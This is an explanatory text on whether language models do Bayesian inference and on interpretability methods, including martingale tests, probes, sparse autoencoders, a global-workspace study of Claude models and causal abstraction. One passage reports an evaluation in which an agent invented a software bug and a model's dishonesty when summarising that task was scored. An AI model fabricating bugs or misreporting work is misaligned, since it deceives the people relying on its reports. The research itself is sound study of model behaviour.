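For a coin of unknown bias, each hypothesis is a possible chance of heads. With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After 3 heads in 4 tosses, it is 4/6, or 2/3.

### What "as if" leaves open

The same forecasts can come from an urn that starts with one ball marked H and one marked T and gains a ball marked with the result after each toss. The chance of drawing an H is always (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), although the urn contains no hypotheses and nobody has applied Bayes' theorem. Likewise, we could not tell from a network's forecasts alone whether it kept two counts or represented a probability for every possible bias.

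Training also gives a reason to expect a good fit. It penalizes a language model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out the standard proof that the Bayesian forecast has the lowest average penalty if the training tasks vary at random. Any mechanism that predicts these tasks nearly as well as possible will therefore make nearly Bayesian predictions on them. A close fit shows that training succeeded, but it is weak evidence about which mechanism training produced.

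### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a property that every Bayesian forecaster must have, whatever the prior. Their test applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin. For such data, a Bayesian's expected next forecast equals the current forecast. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale.

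In the coin example, the present forecast is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The forecaster expects a head with probability 2/3, so the expected next forecast is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 10/21 + 4/21 = 2/3

Someone who expects her forecast to rise after the next toss should raise it now, because she bases that expectation on information she already has.

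A forecaster who exaggerates the evidence can fail the test. Suppose she squares the numbers of balls in the urn, which turns 4 to 2 into 16 to 4 and gives heads a probability of 80%. Another head would change the ratio to 25 to 4 and her forecast to 86%, while a tail would change them to 16 to 9 and 64%. Her expected next forecast, weighted by her own probabilities, is about 82%, which is higher than her current 80%.

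Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiments, they typically gave a model 50 tosses and had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average outcome drifted along the generated sequences and whether earlier outcomes predicted later changes. They used a reference Bayesian model to determine the range of results to expect by chance.

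Most models passed over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a verbal task about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures over 100 tosses are the weakest part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The failures on shorter sequences are harder to explain this way, but even they refute only the combination of two assumptions, that the model updates by Bayes' theorem and that it treats the list in its prompt as exchangeable. A model trained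 on human writing, where order usually matters, might not treat the list as exchangeable.

### Retests and replies

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer could influence the next. Its average probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the text with five answers sampled separately removed much of the drift.

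Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. They suggest that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty and keep later answers consistent with them, which is close to how the urn works.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to extended reasoning. It measures how well a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes by the end of the reasoning. If a model regularly becomes more confident in beliefs it already held confidently, the change is predictable and counts as entrenchment.

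Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much the departures cost. If the Bayesian forecast gives outcome x probability b(x) and the model gives it q(x), the cost in bits is

Σ b(x) × log₂ (b(x)/q(x))

Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 2/3, and a model gives 60% for one order of the tosses and a little over 73% for another. Each forecast is wrong and adds about 0.015 bits of loss, but their average is almost exactly right. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average loss from using a single order is never less than the loss of the averaged forecast. They call a model Bayesian "in expectation" in this sense.

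After 256 yes-or-no examples, the loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. An even split was first mixed into each forecast at 1% weight to rule out zero probabilities. These losses are small, but with that many examples almost any sensible method gives the same forecast.

Small samples are more informative. With four examples of a four-way outcome, the 7B model's forecasts, averaged over the order of the examples, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies, which give an outcome no chance until it has occurred. Frequencies calculated after adding one to every count matched the model's forecasts almost as well as the Bayesian reference did. As Chlon and colleagues explain, adding one gives the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior. The experiment is therefore evidence against raw frequencies, but it can't distinguish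 Bayesian inference from the urn.

They also intervened on Qwen2.5-7B by copying the part of the hidden state that carried the counts in one prompt into a run on another. This restored about 88% of the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model favoured one outcome, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The result is evidence that Qwen uses the counts, as the urn model and a Bayesian model both do.

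### Networks trained on tasks with a known posterior

Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior. In one task, each problem uses a new secret code that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After seeing some of the pairs, a Bayesian spreads probability evenly over the unused outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes, so the transformer could not have memorised them. The entropy of its predictions matched the Bayesian's to within 0.003 bits on average.

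The second task required the network to track the latent state of a hidden Markov model. On sequences of the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at one and a half times that length and 0.029 bits at two and a half times. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise as strong evidence that the network learned a general step-by-step update. The rise could also come from an approximation that training had tuned to short sequences, since the error on the longest sequences was almost 400 times the error at the training length.

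These results show that transformers can produce nearly exact Bayesian forecasts on new problems. A network without attention or memory failed badly on both tasks, but an LSTM came about as close as a transformer on the secret codes, although the two process text very differently. On the codes, a network could also reach the right forecast by crossing off used outputs, without considering any complete code. Agarwal and colleagues say their Bayesian claim is about the function from inputs to outputs, and they study the network's internals separately.

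Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, reached a less favourable result with transformers trained to choose among options with unknown payoffs. Their Bayesian benchmark was Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the posterior and picks the best option under it. In theory, one of the training methods produces a network that does the same, if the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough.

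Chen and colleagues defined a Bayesian posterior sampler entirely by its behaviour, so a network could qualify without representing any hypotheses. They tested two consequences of this definition. A network's choices should not change when the records in its prompt are rearranged or replaced by others with the same relevant totals, and its choice probabilities should form a martingale. The networks consistently failed the first test, and the two variants that could also generate payoffs failed the second, even when their decisions closely matched those of Thompson sampling. The failures remained when the networks were designed so that the order of the records made no difference.

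The two results are compatible, because a network can be close to Bayesian and still fail a sensitive test. Agarwal and colleagues measured how large the errors were, while Chen and colleagues tested whether any were systematic. The failures are more informative about the causal claim than the close matches are. A proven departure rules out any mechanism that would carry out the Bayesian calculation exactly, but even a perfect match would not distinguish between the urn, the crossing-off rule and many other mechanisms.

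### How far a different prior can go

Changing a Bayesian model's prior can often fix a poor fit. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every language model they tested was biased towards heads before it was given any tosses. They attribute most departures from the ideal forecast to such priors rather than to faulty updating, and they do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

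An urn that starts with 7 H balls and 3 T balls represents a preference for heads. The first forecast is 70% heads. After 25 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast is 32/110, or 29%, compared with 25.5% from the uniform prior. This kind of prior explains a bias that fades as evidence accumulates.

An urn can't explain every error. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave the coin task to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. An urn's forecast always lies between its starting forecast and the observed frequency, so no choice of starting balls would make it overshoot that frequency.

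With an unusual prior, a Bayesian forecast can be more extreme than the observed frequency. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of 90%, so she gives the next toss an 89% chance of heads, well above the observed 75%. An analyst who picks the prior after seeing the forecasts can therefore accommodate too little updating, too much updating or a bias towards heads.

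If every hypothesis describes a coin with a fixed bias, then under any prior the order of the tosses doesn't matter and the expected forecast stays the same. This makes the martingale test valuable. Falck and colleagues report that replacing their uniform prior with one that strongly expects tails changed the range of acceptable results by only about 0.0001.

The analyst has to change the likelihood to avoid these failures. Gupta and colleagues did something similar in an experiment where the coin's bias switched from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 tosses. Standard updating did not fit the language models' forecasts, so they multiplied the old counts by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new toss. This discounting fitted some models' forecasts almost perfectly, but it is also a reasonable way to forecast a coin whose bias may change.

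The discounted forecaster shows how little it can mean to pass the martingale test. If its counts add up to N and its forecast is m, its expected next forecast is

(γmN + m)/(γN + 1) = m

It passes for any γ, but its predictions depend on the order of the flips. With γ = 0.9 and starting counts of one each, it gives heads a probability of 65% after three heads and then a tail, but 71% after a tail and then three heads. A Bayesian who believed the coin's bias was fixed would give the same probability in both cases.

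The Bayesian account is empty if the analyst can choose any likelihood. The analyst can propose a single hypothesis with a prior of 1 and define its likelihood as the probabilities the network assigns to each sequence. A Bayesian model built this way fits any language model perfectly, including those that fail all of these tests.

A Bayesian account becomes informative again if something other than the model's predictions determines the prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) derives two candidate priors from the training data. One covers only the tasks the network has seen, and the other covers the whole range those tasks were drawn from. Across several settings, the network's behaviour shifted from matching the first prior to matching the second as the training tasks became more varied. The paper explains the balance between the two by how well each predicts and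 how complex it is. This account is much more constrained than one whose prior is chosen to fit the predictions, but it still describes the network's behaviour rather than its internal structure.

### Fits to people and language models

Researchers have also fitted the same Bayesian models to people and language models. One way to avoid choosing an arbitrary prior is to ask each respondent for theirs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared each respondent's final probability with the one implied by their own prior and likelihoods. People, GPT-4o and Claude all gave probabilities that differed from the Bayesian answer by statistically significant amounts but were broadly accurate.

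This was an easy test for the language models. In 99.0% of GPT-4o's responses and 95.6% of Claude's, the likelihoods implied that the evidence was impossible under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero, so a model could score well just by giving a very high final probability.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian ones, and that the models still departed from Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to follow it. Prompts could also make large models follow specific non-Bayesian rules. A fitted rule may therefore describe how a model responds to one prompt rather than a fixed way of handling evidence.

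*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the other three showed it 50% of the time. Players chose a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then had to name the unusual one. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished averaged about 61%, similar to the best language models.

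Extended reasoning mainly helped language models use the evidence they had. It reduced the loss in success rate at that stage by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. People chose buttons almost optimally and lost more when drawing the conclusion, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern.

To explain these differences, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model that starts from the Bayesian posterior and adds adjustable departures from it, such as forgetting old evidence, favouring particular buttons and choosing less decisively. For every person or language model they fitted, it predicted new choices better than that player's overall choice frequencies did. Fitting it to simulated players generally recovered the correct settings, although the memory setting was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random.

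These checks make the fit a good summary of behaviour, but choice frequencies are a weak baseline because they ignore the evidence in each game. A simple tally would be a stronger baseline. Relative to a button with no results, each red makes a button 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be the unusual one, and each green makes it 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. A player can add up the logarithms of these ratios, giving a button 0.59 points for each red and subtracting 1.61 for each green. She will then rank the buttons exactly as a Bayesian would, without calculating a probability, and forgetting or indecision could affect her tally in the same ways as a Bayesian's calculation. Guiomar and colleagues also compared the fitted quantities with hidden states in one language model, but they describe that evidence as correlational.

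## Structure decoded from hidden states

We can't tell from choices alone whether a player tallies points or applies Bayes' theorem. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the hidden states, usually starting with a probe.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's hidden states contain the step "Rex is a B". She could write a few thousand problems like Rex's, with premises that make the step true in half of them. She runs the network on each problem and records the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position. The simplest probe then calculates

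p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network, until p is high when Rex is a B and low when he isn't. The researcher scores the probe on problems left out of its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

A high probe score shows that the hidden states contain something that predicts the label, but this may not be the label itself. If "every A is a B" appears only in the problems where Rex is a B, the probe could succeed by detecting that sentence. Even if the hidden states represent the conclusion, the rest of the network may not use it.

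Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used probes to test whether hidden states indicate which sentences in a trace matter to the answer. They deleted sentences from five models' solutions to mathematics problems and labelled each one "removable" or "important" according to whether the model could still reliably reach the right answer without it. The probes distinguished the two at least 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The hidden states depended only on the sentence and the text before it, so they contained this information before the model wrote any steps that relied on the sentence.

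The same type of classifier did worse when it was given word counts or general-purpose sentence summaries instead. It scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower with hidden states computed from the sentence alone, without the earlier reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, scored 60% or less, but that comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while Gemini had only instructions.

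Nikankin and colleagues show that information about importance is much easier to extract from a model's hidden states than from the text. They conclude that the hidden states contain more of this information, but strictly that can't be right, because the network computes them from the text alone. The finding is still useful, though a high probe score does not show that the model uses this information to generate the text that follows.

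### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these labels. The network could not have learned them, because the researchers had made them up. A probe that does well on this control task must have memorised which word goes with which label. Their measure is

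selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe scores 96% on the real task and 93% on the control task, for a selectivity of 3 points. A smaller probe scores 94% and 64%, for a selectivity of 30 points. The smaller probe is less accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is better evidence about the network.

The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In ELMo, a 2018 language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second but much more selective on the second. It is therefore unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

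Because the premises already settle whether Rex is a B, a probe could deduce the answer from them, and selectivity doesn't rule this out. A control task's labels are random and can't be deduced from the text, so the task measures only how well a probe memorises. Even the simple probe above can make this deduction. If one number in the hidden state is 1 when the text includes "Rex is an A" and another is 1 when it includes "every A is a B", the probe can add them and check whether the total exceeds 1.5.

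Better problems make it harder for the probe to work out the answer itself. Suppose Rex may be an A or a D, and the rule may be that all As are Bs or that all Ds are Bs. Whether Rex is a B then depends on whether his letter matches the one in the rule. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers can't check for a match if the hidden state stores the two letters separately. If the probe still gets the answer right, the network has probably done at least some of the matching.

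### Beliefs arranged in a triangle

Most probes look for a single label. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a much more detailed prediction, that transformers' hidden states would contain the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian observer in the right geometrical arrangement. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models of their own design, so they could calculate what the observer would believe after every token.

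One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps. It outputs 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. The latent state is the position in this cycle. An observer who sees only the digits, and doesn't know where the cycle started, begins by giving each position a probability of 1/3. If she then sees a 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the fixed 1 step as from the random step, so she now gives probability 2/3 to the random step coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0 step.

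In general, let η be the list of probabilities for the latent states. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, writes token x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

With three latent states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, which outputs the letters A, B and C, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

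To look for this pattern, Shai and colleagues recorded the final layer's hidden state a, a list of 64 numbers, for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the table W and constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the ideal belief. The plotted values of Wa + c formed the fractal.

Three of the controls address the objection that a fit from 64 numbers down to two dimensions could produce almost any pattern. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced the pattern on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it does not come simply from the architecture or the transformer's random starting values.

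Mess3 is nevertheless an easier test than the picture suggests. The ideal forecast for the next letter is a weighted sum of the probabilities in η. Because Mess3 has three letters and three latent states, η can also be calculated from the forecast. A network must have its forecast available in the final layer to output it, so any network that predicts Mess3 well should show something close to the fractal there, however it arrived at the forecast.

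A harder test is whether a network's hidden states distinguish between contexts that give the same next-token forecast. The cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit provides an example. After "01", the observer knows that the random digit is next. After "10", she thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token forecast would lose this distinction.

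Shai and colleagues ran such a test with a process that generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token forecast. The regression failed on the final layer, where the network needs only the forecast, but succeeded when they combined the hidden states from all the layers. Distances between the decoded points closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). Combining layers gives the regression more numbers to use, so comparisons with shuffled data and untrained networks matter more here. Even so, this is much better evidence than the fractal that the network represents beliefs and not only forecasts.

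Decoding beliefs from hidden states does not show that the network distinguishes every latent state the analyst has named. Suppose we split one of Mess3's three states into two identical copies and let a fair coin decide at each step which copy the process is in. The new model produces text with the same distribution. An ideal observer always divides the original state's probability equally between the copies, so a linear map can recover the observer's beliefs about all four states as well as it recovered those about three. Glymour's splitting of *m* into *a* and *b* has the same fault.

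It also doesn't show how the network calculates the beliefs. Bayes' theorem gives each belief from the previous one, in order, whereas attention processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up the information from each. Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers, Daniel Filan and Adam Shai studied this mismatch in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They modified the equations for ideal prediction to fit what attention can compute. The modified equations predicted in detail which tokens the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) would draw information from and how the resulting hidden states would be arranged.

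They describe the result as a parallel version of partial Bayesian inference. On this account, these transformers represent Bayesian beliefs but do not apply Bayes' theorem one token at a time.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

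h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises the total size of the coefficients f, so most of them are zero for any one hidden state. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. To interpret one, they typically give a language model some passages in which the feature is active and ask it for a description, such as "days of the week". They then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active in new text.

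In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and to versions with randomised parameters. The standard scores often did not distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones, so a high score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

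An autoencoder can find interpretable features in a random transformer because the transformer scrambles the same input in the same way every time. If "Tuesday" always adds roughly the same numbers to the hidden state, the autoencoder can find that direction, and "active on the word Tuesday" will describe it accurately. The feature is real, but it reflects the text that went into the network.

A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from researchers who accept the results but attribute them partly to the automatic description step. A better scoring method might distinguish trained networks from random ones, for example by giving less credit to features that track single words. But researchers would still need to test the method on random networks to know that it was better.

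Maxime Méloux and colleagues turn this into a general argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to an experiment by the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity in response. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and if a researcher tests 10,000 of them at a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand, about ten will look active by chance. Bennett's team was warning researchers who did not correct for this.

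Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate from data, like a sample mean. Researchers should report how uncertain the explanation is, test it against stated alternatives, and ask whether the data could identify a single explanation.

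Suppose a trained network's features score 0.78 on average. If 20 random networks average 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the trained network is only one standard deviation above them, and its score is unremarkable. If they average 0.60 with the same standard deviation, the trained network is nine standard deviations above them, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

However, beating a random network is weak evidence of reasoning, because a network that has learned which words go together but only completes patterns would also beat it. To test whether a network derives "Rex is a B", it is more useful to compare it with a trained network known not to derive it, though such a network is harder to obtain than a random one.

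### A theory of consciousness as the formal structure

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked whether Claude models have something that plays the role of the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory from neuroscience, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

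Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the hidden states for each token in the model's vocabulary. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state would change the final layer's hidden states, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 passages of text. The average is a table J. The lens then scores every token by

softmax(U · norm(J h))

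where norm rescales the numbers, U is the table the model itself uses to turn final hidden states into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write now or later. No one labels any examples, so there are no labels to memorise.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither appeared in the output. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The tuned lens, an older tool trained to match the model's final output, tends to show that output instead of the intermediate results. So how researchers build a decoder can affect what they find with it.

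They also edited the model's hidden states. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8" without writing "spider". When they replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both larger models. As in Lindsey and colleagues' Texas example, each swap should produce a particular wrong answer if the models use the intermediate step, so these results are strong evidence that they do. Researchers test whole algorithms with interchange interventions, which work on a similar principle.

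Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to find the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction contains a little of "eight" and so changes the answer directly.

A test with Spanish passages shows particularly clearly that information can be decoded from a model's hidden states even when the model isn't using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a question about the passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so the readouts alone gave no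 reason to think that the model used the representation in some of them but not others.

### What would have counted against a workspace

Several of these results could have been different. If the swaps had left the answers unchanged, the decoded concepts would have been present without helping to produce the answers. If swapping "Spanish" had also changed the language the model wrote in, the lens would have found a general representation of the language rather than one reserved for flexible use.

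Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens directions have a special role or whether the rest of the representation works equally well without them. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states, then split it into the part made of lens directions and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when they prevented the swap from influencing the lens directions at later layers.

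Other parts of the theory are harder to refute. A workspace should make the same content available to many processes, so replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 such swaps, 76 gave the predicted answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Failures were more common where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. This could mean that the model was computing outside the workspace, or that the lens had missed part of the workspace. Unless the second explanation can be ruled out, a failed swap is only weak evidence against the theory.

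The theory also predicts that automatic tasks will not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks that seemed automatic by comparison with people, but they note that it was not always obvious beforehand which tasks would need the workspace. They suggest that automatic processing in language models could be defined as processing that does not depend on the workspace. Under that definition, the prediction would be true whatever the experiments showed.

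Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, asked for a riskier test. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they explain that content enters the human workspace in an all-or-nothing way, which they call ignition. The draft they first read had not shown ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the hidden states changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two.

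The prediction came before the result, which counts in its favour, and the sharp switch appeared in a measurement that did not involve the lens. But a network without a workspace might also have to determine which country a sentence is about before it can use any facts about that country. The result is therefore better evidence against a model that blends meanings throughout than for a workspace in particular.

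Another prediction was that, if the model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise a task in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

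In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for reporting and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second, and they note that even humans may not have such modules or broadcast information to all of them.

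They also point out that the lens picks out directions that affect what the model writes, so the unusually wide influence of those directions inside the network is not surprising. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens directions with a rotated copy, which kept the angles between them but pointed elsewhere, and found that attention heads passed on the originals more strongly and accurately. But rotation removes the connection to the output, so the difference could still be due to that connection. A closer comparison would use directions that affect the output just as much but don't correspond to words.

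*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* credits the workspace hypothesis with useful predictions about the lens but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after seeing the results. In a comment on the review, a reader reported one small, unreviewed test of whether the lens could detect hidden properties in a model's input. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies in the text, a gap smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden property, the lens did no better than chance.

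## Testing a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network

Replacing "spider" with "ant" in a model's hidden states tests for a single intermediate concept. A complete algorithm has several intermediate values and a rule for combining them, so it predicts the effect of changing any one of those values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

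To find the matching intervention, the researcher needs an alignment map, a function τ that says which part of the network's hidden state stands for which variable of the algorithm. It also says what value a given list of numbers stands for. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the formal theory. In simplified form, causal abstraction requires that for every input x, and every value h that has a meaning under the map,

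τ(network run on x with h inserted) = algorithm run on τ(x) with τ(h) inserted

The researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the input and the intervention and then run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same values. In his reply to Putnam, Chalmers similarly required that the parts of a system affect each other correctly in every combination, not only in those that occurred.

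Most lists of numbers never occur as hidden states, and the map gives them no meaning. An interchange intervention avoids these lists by copying in a value that the network computed for another input. The input that the network is processing is the *base*, and the input that supplies the copied value is the *source*.

### Swapping one equality

Suppose a network receives four objects and must output whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use this hierarchical equality task to study reasoning about relations. The obvious algorithm computes L (whether the left pair matches) and R (whether the right pair matches), and answers true if L and R are equal.

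A researcher who thinks she has found the part of the hidden state that stands for L can test it as follows:

1. Run the network on the source input (d, e, f, f) and record the numbers in the L part. The left pair differs, so these numbers should stand for "false".
2. Run the network on the base input (a, a, b, c). Here L is true and R is false, so the normal answer is false.
3. At the chosen layer, overwrite the L part with the recorded numbers and leave the rest of the hidden state alone.
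4. Let the network finish, and read its answer.

After the same swap in the algorithm, L and R are both false, so the answer should change to true. This is a strict test because the network normally outputs false for both the base and the source. If the swap had only carried over the source's answer, the network would still output false.

Another algorithm for this task stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. It makes the same prediction for this swap, because replacing the first a with d gives (d, a, b, c), where neither pair matches. But if the source is (d, d, e, f), copying L replaces "true" with "true", so the answer should stay false, whereas copying the first object still gives (d, a, b, c), so the answer should change to true. The researcher therefore needs many pairs of inputs, including some for which rival algorithms predict different answers.

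### Counting the successes

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Here are four swaps of L:

| Base | Source | Copied value of L | Value of R in the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a, b, c) | (d, e, f, f) | false | false | true |
| (a, a, b, c) | (d, d, e, f) | true | false | false |
| (a, b, c, c) | (d, d, e, f) | true | true | true |
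| (a, b, c, d) | (e, e, f, f) | true | false | false |

If the network gives the predicted answer in three of the four cases, its IIA is 75%.

Geiger and colleagues point out that with three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Any input can be the base and any can be the source, so there are 81² = 6,561 swaps of L. Swapping L and R together, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441 swaps. A researcher can run every swap in a task this small but must sample them in a larger one.

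A score means little without the chance level. Suppose the researcher has picked a part of the hidden state that has no effect at all. The network then gives its usual answer after every swap, and this is correct whenever the base and the source have the same value of L. If she draws the three shapes at random, a pair matches one time in three, so L is the same in

1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9

of the swaps. An alignment map that has found nothing would score about 56%. If she chooses the inputs so that L is true half the time, it would score 50%. She can also count only the swaps that should change the answer, on which a part with no effect would score zero.

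### An early test with natural logic

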